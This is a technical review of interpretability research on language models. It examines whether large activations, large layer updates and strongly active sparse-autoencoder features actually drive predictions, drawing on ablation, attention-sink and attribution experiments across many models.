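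Statistics computed over a whole text can also mostly reflect a single token. In the example, the first token holds 99% of the total squared length while the large value is present. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the largest squared singular value of the matrix of token vectors is at least the squared length of its longest row. When the first token's vector is this much longer than the rest, the main direction of variation is almost the same as the direction of that vector. The paper uses this to explain why representations in middle layers appear to collapse into very few dimensions.

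The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected tokens or report them separately. A median over tokens also works, since only a few tokens have massive activations.

### From a huge vector to an attention sink

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that in one model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens. In Llama-style models, massive activations lead to attention sinks in four steps.

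1. **Normalisation makes the vector nearly constant.** Llama-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, so RMSNorm scales each to length 64, before the learned gains. The pair (2,622, 1,547) becomes about (55.1, 32.5), and the pair (802, 477) becomes about (55.0, 32.7). An ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004 in one vector and 0.014 in the other. The two tokens differ more than threefold in length and may have nothing else in common, yet the next sublayer receives almost the same input from both.
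2. **The keys become nearly constant too.** A head scores each token by the inner product of a query, computed at the position that is reading, and a key, computed at the token it might read. The normalised vector has only a few large entries, so its key is almost the same on every text.
3. **Many heads favour that key.** In Llama-2-7B, the scores of ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while those of tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The softmax turns this into a large difference in attention. If the sink scores 1 and fifty other tokens each score −3, the sink receives 52% of the attention.
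4. **The head adds little to the stream.** Its output is an average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention, and sink tokens tend to have unusually short value vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that the sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every position that read from them.

At a sink, then, neither the length of the stream nor the attention weight shows how much information moves to other tokens.

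### Zero against the mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by replacing them at the layer where they first appear and then running the rest of the model. Setting four of these activations in Llama-2-7B to zero made perplexity overflow and lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did not harm performance. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

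The model's predictions depend on the large values being present, but the variation in these values from text to text has no measurable effect. The largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with the average typically changes the stream by several times the length of an ordinary token's whole vector. This is harmless because the massive activations at a token rise and fall nearly together, which changes the vector's length but hardly its direction. Setting them to zero changes the direction completely, which an estimate based on small changes, such as the pulled-back metric, would miss.

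Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for seven of them. Replacing the largest activations with the mean left all seven perplexities unchanged to two decimal places.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
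| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Zeroing was also almost harmless in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. Models can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on a value thousands of times larger than its neighbours. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would damage. The damage tended to be worst where the values rose suddenly, stayed level and fell suddenly, but Gemma-7B did not fit this pattern. Zeroing may do little harm in some models because they write their massive activations in several stages, so later layers can write them again after they are zeroed once.

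The results for the mean are weaker evidence than they look, because these runs began every text with the same special marker. The causal mask prevents a marker at the first position from drawing on later tokens, so its residual stream is identical on every text and carries no information about the text. Replacing a value there with its mean therefore changes nothing, and in these runs only massive activations at other tokens provide a test of the claim. The original experiment left out the marker, so its first token varied between texts.

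### Removing the write or clamping the coordinates

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the update that the first feed-forward sublayer of Llama-3-8B writes at the marker, which creates the massive activations. The marker's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to about a hundred times their length. In the affected layers, 85% to 100% of the heads had given the marker at least 30% of their attention on average, and none did after the removal.

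Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three most extreme coordinates at zero or at their median after every layer, and compared this with holding three random coordinates. The marker's share of attention changed as follows:

| Model | Intact | Three largest coordinates held |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.547 | 0.550 |
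| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 |

In Llama, the attention that had gone to the marker spread over many tokens, and attention to the previous token barely changed. The sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia evidently don't depend on these coordinates. Yet the loss rose in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 nats to 8.3–14.1, while holding random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. The coordinates must therefore do something other than support sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

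This seems to contradict Owen and colleagues, who found that zeroing did almost no harm in GPT-2. But they changed individual values at one layer, while Li changed whole coordinates throughout the network. Li's change also removes whatever those coordinates hold at ordinary tokens, so the damage can't all be attributed to the massive activations. The test also used only eight texts.

### Models with one and not the other

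Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the design or training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, one part at a time. The third column shows the share of attention heads that use the first token as a sink.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A squashing function on each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
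| A gate on attention outputs that depends on the input | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

The squashing function gave the most sinks and one of the smallest maximum activations, while training only on later positions gave the largest activations and few sinks. Perplexity was about the same in both cases. Removing massive activations from a trained Llama model destroys its sinks because that model learned to form sinks using those activations, but a model trained under other conditions can form sinks in other ways.

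Owen and colleagues found much the same with a squashing function in a billion-parameter model. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, attention remained concentrated, though less strongly, and average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.9%.

### Why training produces them

Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret massive activations as implicit biases, constants that the model adds to its attention outputs through a repurposed token. If they are right, a model with a built-in constant should not need massive activations. When they gave each head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value, the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. But in the Llama-style model of Owen and colleagues, the largest activation was slightly higher with the same addition, at 1,512.

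Another explanation is that the softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one. A head with no useful output for a token must still attend to something, so it attends to a token whose short value vector adds little. If so, a gate that lets heads switch off their own output should make sinks unnecessary, and in the table the gate removed nearly all the sinks and most of the large values. This explains sinks better than massive activations, since the model with the squashing function had plenty of sinks without massive activations.

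The two explanations differ over whether the sink's small contribution is useful. One test would be to delete the sink's value vector in a trained model while keeping all attention weights fixed. If heads use sinks only to avoid changing the representation, the deletion should be harmless. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes a related function, that massive activations and sinks together keep attention from mixing the tokens' representations too much.

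Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look at training instead of the forward pass. Every position that attends to a sink sends part of its gradient back to it. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to sink $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output there, the gradient at the sink's value vector is

$$\sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t.$$

At the input to attention, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. The gradient that RMSNorm passes back is roughly inversely proportional to the length of its input vector. On this account, massive activations protect the rest of the network from the first token's large gradient by making that token's vector much longer.

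To test it, they trained a model with a standard forward pass but weakened the gradients of short value vectors in the backward pass. The massive activations shrank substantially, but many sinks remained. An explanation based only on the forward pass wouldn't predict this, because the change gave heads no new way to add a constant or do nothing. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that output gates also weaken the gradient reaching the sink, so the success of gating also fits this account.

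Gradient pressure can't be the only cause. The model trained only on later positions had fewer than a third as many sink heads, but its activations were ten times as large. Turning off weight decay also reduced sinks while tripling the largest activation. Gradient pressure could help explain why the values grow during training, but not the zeroing results, which show that later layers in some trained models depend on those values.

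Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations are a removable side effect of the architecture. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that they are not. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream and a protected stream that alone determines the output, and found that the protected stream developed its own outlier at the first token. But the average magnitude of the outlier's largest coordinate was only 7 times the median coordinate's, compared with 28 times in an ordinary model. Normalising queries and keys reduced the ratio to about the same level without making predictions noticeably worse. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a stronger counterexample from Park and colleagues, whose 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser other than Adam, did not develop the usual outliers.

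## Whether tokens that change most drive predictions

A layer's update can be large at one token and small at the next, so tokens can also be ranked by update size. A large update at one position might change the prediction made there, the predictions made at later positions, or both. Size is a poor guide to importance for sink tokens, whose vectors often change more than any others but pass on almost nothing specific to the text.

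### The part of an update that a simple map misses

For the prediction made at the same position, the closest test is by Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*. Some of what a layer does to a token's vector depends only on that vector, and a simple map may be able to imitate it. Yoo therefore splits the vector after layer $l$ into two parts:

$$h_{l+1} = T(h_l) + r.$$

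To find $T$ for a given token, Yoo takes the 64 tokens in the sample with the most similar vectors and fits a linear map from their vectors before the layer to their vectors after it. Applying the map to the token's own vector gives $T(h_l)$, and $r$ is the difference between $h_{l+1}$ and $T(h_l)$. The relative error is the length of $r$ divided by the length of $h_{l+1}$.

To measure influence, Yoo replaces $h_{l+1}$ with $T(h_l)$, runs the remaining layers, and computes the KL divergence between the original and new next-token predictions. This removes exactly $r$, so the relative error is also the relative size of the intervention. The mean rank correlation between relative error and KL divergence was 0.91 for Pythia-70M, between 0.80 and 0.88 for three larger Pythia models, and 0.32 for DistilGPT2. For two Mamba models, which use a state space mechanism instead of attention, it was 0.61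 and 0.87.

Most of these correlations are much higher than those between angular change and lost accuracy across layers, but they use the size of the unpredicted part rather than the whole update. If $T$ perfectly reproduces a layer's long update, the relative error and the KL divergence are both zero, even if deleting the update would ruin the prediction. The distinction matters because the whole update points in almost the same direction as the predictable part, while $r$ often makes an angle of more than 60 degrees with it. Yoo does not report how well the length of the whole update predicts the effect of removing it. The map must also reproduce the old stream that the layer passes on, so any error in copying it counts towards $r$.

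Yoo also compared the linear maps with small neural networks, at low, medium and high levels of error.

| Level of error | Linear map: relative error | KL (nats) | Correlation | Small network: relative error | KL (nats) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.0006 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.0013 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.0027 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.0019 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.0075 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.0025 | 0.53 |
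| All | 0.41 | 0.0036 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.0019 | 0.73 |

For the linear maps, the average KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. From the low to the high level, the error rises by a factor of 3.4 and the divergence by a factor of 12. But within the high level, the error is almost useless for identifying which replacements change the prediction most, so much of the overall correlation of 0.82 must come from differences between levels. At the high level, the two kinds of map have similar errors, yet the linear map causes three times as much divergence. The difference in the squared length of their errors would account for only about 18% more divergence, so the linear map's errors probably lie in directions to which the output is more sensitive.

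Yoo does not equate $r$ with information from other tokens, because $r$ can also contain nonlinear processing of the token itself. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, isolate the contextual part more directly. They predict an attention head's output from its average behaviour and measure how far the actual output deviates from it. In tasks that a model has to infer from examples in the prompt, they selected the heads with the largest deviations and injected those deviations into other runs. Selecting heads this way took a single forward pass, and the model performed the task about as well as it did with heads chosen by measuring their causal effects.

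The same method shows that attention updates can contain nothing specific to the context. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head's output with its average for the tokens involved left the loss unchanged. The replacement began to affect the loss around the time the models learned to continue repeated text.

### Frequent tokens change more, rare tokens influence more

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured separately how much a token changes and how much it influences other tokens. They trained six-layer transformers on the same text for three tasks: translation, next-word prediction, and masked language modelling, in which the model fills in hidden words.

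They measured change by comparing the vectors of a group of tokens in adjacent layers using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely a linear map could turn one set of vectors into the other. Doubling every vector or rotating them all together counts as no change, so this differs from measuring changes in length or angle. To measure influence, they prevented other tokens from attending to the chosen token at one layer and calculated how much the other tokens' vectors changed.

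In the translation and next-word models, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones but generally had less influence on other tokens. In the next-word model, the difference in change faded towards the top layers. Parts of speech followed the same pattern, with prepositions and conjunctions changing more and influencing other tokens less. This may be because a word like "of" carries little information without its context, while a rare name already carries information that is useful at other positions.

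In the masked model, by contrast, rare tokens changed more in the upper layers, where the model reconstructs the identity of each word, and they were not the most influential in the lower layers. Voita and colleagues suspected that training on masked and randomly replaced words had taught the model not to rely too heavily on any one word before processing its context. To test this, they retrained the other two models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared, so that influence depends at least partly on how a model is trained.

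These results show that the tokens that change most aren't necessarily the ones that influence others most, but they don't establish a general inverse relation. The method compares groups, so it can't show whether a token that changes more than another equally frequent token has less influence. It also measures influence on other tokens' vectors, which may not affect the predictions.

### Replacing the vectors of earlier tokens

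In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer with random vectors of the same length. They left the current token's vector unchanged, ran the remaining layers, and measured the effect on the model's answers. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the original, so the replacement changes each vector by about 1.4 times its length, far more than a typical layer does.

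Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B were asked for the capitals of 194 countries. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the replacement came early in the network, but did not fall when it came in roughly the last 30% of the layers. A change of the same relative size at the same tokens can thus make the answer wrong or have no effect, depending on the layer.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used a gentler intervention that removes only the late updates to earlier tokens. They froze those tokens' vectors at one layer, so that all later layers read the same vectors. This keeps the information already in them. On the capitals test, the updates were unnecessary in about the last half of the network for all three models. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that skipping late layers barely affected later positions.

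The two interventions differ most clearly in arithmetic with single-digit numbers, tested on Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. Freezing the earlier tokens' vectors did little harm from layer 16 of 32, but replacing them with random vectors was harmless only in the last 10% of the layers. The late layers evidently still needed these vectors, but not the late changes to them. Skipping attention from any layer onwards reduced performance to chance.

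Swapping in a meaningful vector shows the same shift with depth. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" in a question about Italy's capital, the models answered "Paris" if the swap came early enough. If it came in about the last third of the network, they still answered "Rome", presumably because the position producing the answer had already received the information about Italy.

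Longer texts gave less consistent results. On SQuAD, a test in which the answer appears in an accompanying paragraph, Llama2-7B tolerated random vectors after 25 to 27 layers, but Mistral and Yi never quite regained their normal scores. Freezing was harmless in Mistral only after 30 of its 32 layers. Random vectors made Llama2's and Mistral's news summaries substantially worse. Some of the harm may come from disrupting sink tokens, because the experiment replaced every earlier vector, including the first.

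### Attention weight, length and direction

To find which earlier tokens matter to a position, researchers often look at attention weights. But a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors,

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each term, $\|\alpha_{ij} v_j\|$, instead of the weight alone. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3. A token with a weight of only 0.1 but a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5.

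In BERT, a masked language model, the separator tokens between passages receive a lot of attention but have short value vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens, so the two largely offset each other, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. An earlier study by Clark and colleagues found that changing the attention to separators did not affect BERT's predictions, which makes sense if separators contribute so little.

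Rarer words tended to have longer value vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). Longer value vectors could be one way that rare tokens have more influence. Voita and colleagues found that rare tokens had more influence in their translation and next-word models, but their masked model did not show the same pattern in its lower layers.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest contribution and compared the results with human word alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0 using the length of the contribution and 29.8 using the attention weight. Agreement with human alignments doesn't show how much a word influences the output, and they did not remove tokens to test this.

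Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, carried out a removal test and added direction to the measure. Their score is the share of the attention output that a token supplies along the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, v_j).$$

The version they tested uses the combined output of all heads in the layer for $o_i$ and ranks tokens by the absolute value of the score. In Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, they set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer and measured perplexity. If a ranking is good, zeroing the highest-ranked tokens should raise perplexity, and zeroing the lowest-ranked tokens should barely change it. Attention weight alone performed worst in both tests. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector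 helped, and adding direction improved the ranking most. They left sink tokens out of the main test because removing them would have distorted the comparison.

This is one of the few direct token-level comparisons of a size measure with alternatives. Size did better than attention weight but worse than size combined with direction. However, the direction used was that of the attention output, not the directions to which the prediction is sensitive.

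The score can also miss the effect of removing a single token. Suppose three tokens contribute $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ to an attention output. The sum is $(0, 2)$, so their scores are 0, 0 and 1. Removing the first two tokens together leaves the output unchanged, consistent with their scores. Removing only the first changes the output to $(-3, 2)$, a change of length 3, while removing only the third causes a change of length 2. The length of each contribution therefore ranks single removals correctly in this example. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed many tokens at once, which probably favours a score that accounts for cancellation.

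They also shrank the sink's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily, which suggests that the sink's small contribution does some useful work.

The ranking of tokens at the attention output can change again before the end of the layer. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi et al., 2024) tracks each token's contribution through the feed-forward sublayer and the steps around it. In GPT-2, the contributions before and after the feed-forward computation had an average rank correlation of about 0.85. Normalisation changed the order more, with a correlation of about 0.62. The residual connection and normalisation also partly cancelled the feed-forward sublayer's effects.

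### Tracing each input token to the prediction

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, follow each input token through the whole network. They record the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the slopes of the feed-forward units in an ordinary run. With these held fixed, every step is linear, and the logits at position $i$ split exactly into one part per input token plus a remainder from the model's constant terms:

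$$z_i = \sum_{k \le i} z'_{i,k} + b_i.$$

The importance of token $k$ is how much the log-probability of the actual next word drops when $z'_{i,k}$ is subtracted from the logits. The decomposition of the logits is exact, but this score doesn't measure the total effect of removing the token, because removal would also change the attention weights, divisors and slopes.

In OPT-125M, a small language model, this score correlated only weakly with attention weights and with the length of the gradient at the input token, though the correlation with the gradient was somewhat stronger. Oh and Schuler point out that the gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is nearly certain of the right word, so it underestimates the importance of every token in the context. The output metric has the same weakness. Oh and Schuler did not compare their score with how much each token's vector changes between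 layers, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the use of plain magnitude.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies whether one language model can stand in for another when explaining predictions. It splits the effect of an input perturbation into the length of the resulting change in representation, the angle between that change and the direction that the output depends on, and the rescaling by normalisation. Across models, the lengths agreed well but the directions agreed poorly. Attention patterns also agreed, even when different tokens affected the models' answers. A token can therefore have an equally strong effect on two models' representations but change their answers in different ways.

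### Saliency scores for reasoning text

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers want to shorten this reasoning to save computation, so they need to know which tokens the answer depends on. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's importance by two interventions. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the reasoning text, $a$ the correct answer and $h_i$ the vectors of reasoning token $i$.

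- Necessity is the fall in the log-probability of $a$ when $h_i$ is set to zero.
- Sufficiency is the rise in the log-probability of $a$ when the model gets the question without the reasoning and $h_i$ replaces the vector at the final position.

Running the model again for each token would take too long, so Zhao and colleagues estimate necessity with the same kind of estimate as attribution patching, $\nabla_{h_i} \log p(a \mid x, c) \cdot h_i$, calculated at each layer. They estimate sufficiency similarly, and each estimate takes one backward pass for the whole text. They then average over layers, giving more weight to layers whose updates point towards the answer's unembedding vector, and combine the two scores.

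Before using the estimates, they measured the actual interventions on 100 solutions to mathematics problems in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of each ranking overlapped by 0.28. If that is the share of tokens in common, it is close to the 0.30 expected by chance. The tokens that the full reasoning depends on are evidently not the ones that help most on their own, so researchers need to define "importance" even when they can intervene.

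In the main test, the researchers kept the highest-scoring tokens in each reasoning text, trained the model on the shortened texts, and measured its accuracy. The table shows how much accuracy on GSM8K fell on average compared with training on the full texts.

| How the tokens were chosen | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| TokenSkip, which uses a separate scoring model | 4.3% | 2.1% |
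| Length of the gradient | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| Attention followed through all layers | 35.1% | 28.8% |
| Total attention received from the answer | 45.2% | 32.6% |

The gradient's length measures how sensitive the answer is to a token's vector but doesn't account for the vector, so the combined score multiplies the two. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with half of all tokens retained, the combined score kept 75% of the numbers in the reasoning, compared with 22% for the attention-based score in the fourth row.

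None of the nine baselines ranks tokens by the length of their vectors or by how much those vectors change from layer to layer. The nearest comparison is in the sufficiency test, where inserting the vectors of the most sufficient tokens recovered much of the information about the answer, but inserting control vectors matched for length did not. So length alone doesn't explain the effect, although it might still help to rank real tokens. The main test is also indirect, because it measures how useful the retained tokens are as training material, not how much the original answer depended on them.

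### How late a prediction settles

Another way to compare tokens is by how their provisional predictions change from layer to layer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines the settling layer as the earliest layer from which the logit lens's top token stays the same as the final one. If the top tokens in five successive layers are A, B, A, B and B, the prediction settles at the fourth, although B first appeared at the second. Dividing the settling layer's number by the last layer's, both counted from zero, gives a settling depth between 0 and 1.

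Other definitions use more of the distribution. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares the whole provisional distribution with the final one and classifies a token as "deep-thinking" if the two become close only in the last part of the network. It then calculates the share of such tokens in a generated text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens to find the last layer at which the model's final prediction enters the top candidates, for example the top ten.

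These definitions can disagree, and none of them uses the length of an update. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the last layer moves their probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top token settles only at that layer, but the KL divergence is just 0.0008 nats. A move from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.99 and 0.01 in the last layer gives a divergence of 1.4 nats, even though the top token had already settled.

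In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) calculate, at each layer, the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of a tempting wrong one, such as Springfield and Chicago for the capital of Illinois. "Time to decision" is the layer from which this difference is never negative. "Change of mind" measures how strongly the intermediate layers favoured the wrong answer before the model moved away from it. If the difference is −1, −3 and 2 in layers 1, 2 and 3, both measures equal 3.

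Across 18 language models, both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer. Measures of how predictions developed over the layers also helped predict human behaviour, such as response times, better than the final probabilities alone. These results suggest that late settling is related to difficulty, but they don't test whether tokens with larger updates settle later.

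The final answer can appear at a much earlier layer with the tuned lens, which allows for further processing, than with the logit lens. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens because it shows how close the residual stream is to a state from which the output layer can read the answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that the logit lens is correlational, since it doesn't test what the decoded tokens do in the computation. Early settling does support one causal conclusion, though, because applying the lens is equivalent to removing all later layers. If a prediction has settled by layer 20, skipping the later layers at that position would leave the top token the same. Those layers might still change the probabilities or supply information to later positions. Late settling is harder to interpret, because the lens can make predictions appear to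 settle late by misreading the earlier vectors, as it does in BLOOM and OPT 125M.

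## Whether strongly active features drive predictions

Besides comparing tokens, researchers compare the features within a single token's vector, which a sparse autoencoder writes as

$$h = b + \sum_j a_j d_j + e,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is the feature's activation at this token, and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most activations are zero. Researchers often take a large one as a sign that the feature matters to the prediction.

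Removing feature $j$ changes the stream by a vector of length $a_j \|d_j\|$. If the autoencoder keeps every direction $d_j$ at length 1, the size of the change equals the activation $a_j$. If direction lengths vary, removing a feature with activation 2 and direction length 3 changes the stream as much as removing one with activation 6 and direction length 1.

A feature's activation also differs from the stream's component along that feature's direction, because feature directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the stream is $(3, 4)$. The autoencoder can represent the stream as 5 times the second direction and give the first feature an activation of zero, although the stream's component along the first direction is 3.

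For a small change, the pulled-back metric $G$ estimates the effect of removing the feature as

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_j^2 \; d_j^\top G\, d_j.$$

A feature can therefore fire strongly and have almost no influence, if the output is insensitive to its direction.

### Features that describe the input

Standard autoencoder training rewards an accurate copy of the stream, so the dictionary includes features for anything that takes up much length there. Some of these describe the text the model has already read. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate such "input features" from "output features", which raise the probability of particular next tokens. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, list the 20 tokens it favours most, and calculate two scores:

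- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in the list.
- The output score comes from amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". If the best-ranked token in the list has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $n$ tokens and probability $p$, the score is the increase in $(1 - r/n)\,p$.

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 favours forms of the word "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced fluent text about hair.

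The "primary" feature affects the output, but through a word that isn't in its list. A low output score therefore doesn't prove that a feature has no influence. Also, the score measures the effect of amplifying a feature far beyond its usual level, rather than what its current activation contributes.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both.

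An active feature can also strongly affect the logits of tokens that have no chance of coming next. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this in a one-layer transformer without normalisation, where they could calculate every direct connection from input tokens and features to output tokens. The largest connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They estimated each connection's effect on the predictions with the output metric, averaged over the training text. The connection to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective connections from "IN", and it made the predictions worse.

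Similarly, a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest connections to tokens in Arabic script. But a feature for Chinese text has its largest connections to the tokens it should predict, so large connections are sometimes the useful ones. Turner and colleagues deleted connections throughout the model, starting with those they estimated to have the least effect. Removing 70% this way raised the loss by about 0.01 nats. Deleting the smallest connections first raised the loss more at every fraction removed. A strong activation multiplies all of a feature's connections, including those to implausible tokens.

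### Removing features one at a time

Picozzi tested how well activation predicts influence, using an autoencoder for layer 12 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. The autoencoder keeps the 32 largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Picozzi selected 71 features on one group of texts, and 57 of them were active in a separate group, which gave 303 feature-text pairs. For each pair, Picozzi set the feature to zero, ran the remaining layers and calculated the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

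The rank correlation with the measured divergence was 0.896 for activation and 0.997 for the estimate from the pulled-back metric. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.069 to 0.136, so the metric's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but activation alone gave a good ranking.

Activation probably predicts the outcome so well here because it measures the length of the vector that Picozzi removed, apart from any differences in the lengths of the directions. All the changes also passed through the same later layers, and the outcome was a continuous quantity rather than accuracy. Comparisons between whole layers have none of these advantages.

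The correlation also gives a rough idea of how much sensitivity varied. If activation and sensitivity were independent, a correlation of about 0.9 would mean that the activations varied proportionally about as much as the sensitivities. Activation has more effect on the result because the formula squares it.

The metric's near-perfect ranking suggests that removing one feature out of 32 is usually a small enough change for the formula to work. But a rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted divergences are the right size.

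Picozzi also looked at each feature's effect on particular tokens, which were chosen for that feature beforehand using the first group of texts. The table compares attribution patching with a ratio that divides the squared estimated effect on those tokens by the estimated change in the whole distribution.

| Outcome | Correlation with ratio | Correlation with attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute effect on the chosen tokens | 0.525 | 0.987 |
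| Chosen tokens' share of all the change in probability | 0.935 | 0.506 |
| Whether their probabilities moved in the expected direction | 0.746 | 0.354 |

The better choice depends on whether the aim is to move a chosen answer as far as possible or to avoid disturbing other tokens.

The test covers one layer of a small model and one autoencoder, so it leaves open whether activation works as well for larger models or at other depths. The strong result within layer 12 also doesn't justify comparing activations between layers, because the length of the stream and the sensitivity of the output can both differ. Picozzi did not draw the features at random, and the autoencoder had already discarded weak activations. A wider range of features could make activation look better if it included more small changes, or worse if it included more strong features in insensitive directions.

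### Features for a single token

Some features fire almost exclusively on one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features affect the model's score for their own token. They picked features whose direction clearly matched one token's embedding, set each feature to zero wherever it was active, and measured the change in that token's final logit. As controls, they removed other features from the same autoencoder whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

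Removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing controls in 178 of 208 layers. When the features in Gemma-2-2B were divided into four groups by activation, removing single-token features lowered the logit more than removing controls of similar activation, even in the weakest group. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means removing single-token features always had the larger effect, the difference was 0.27 to 0.43 in the weakest group and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest. The difference was therefore larger among strongly active features, but activation didn't account for it.

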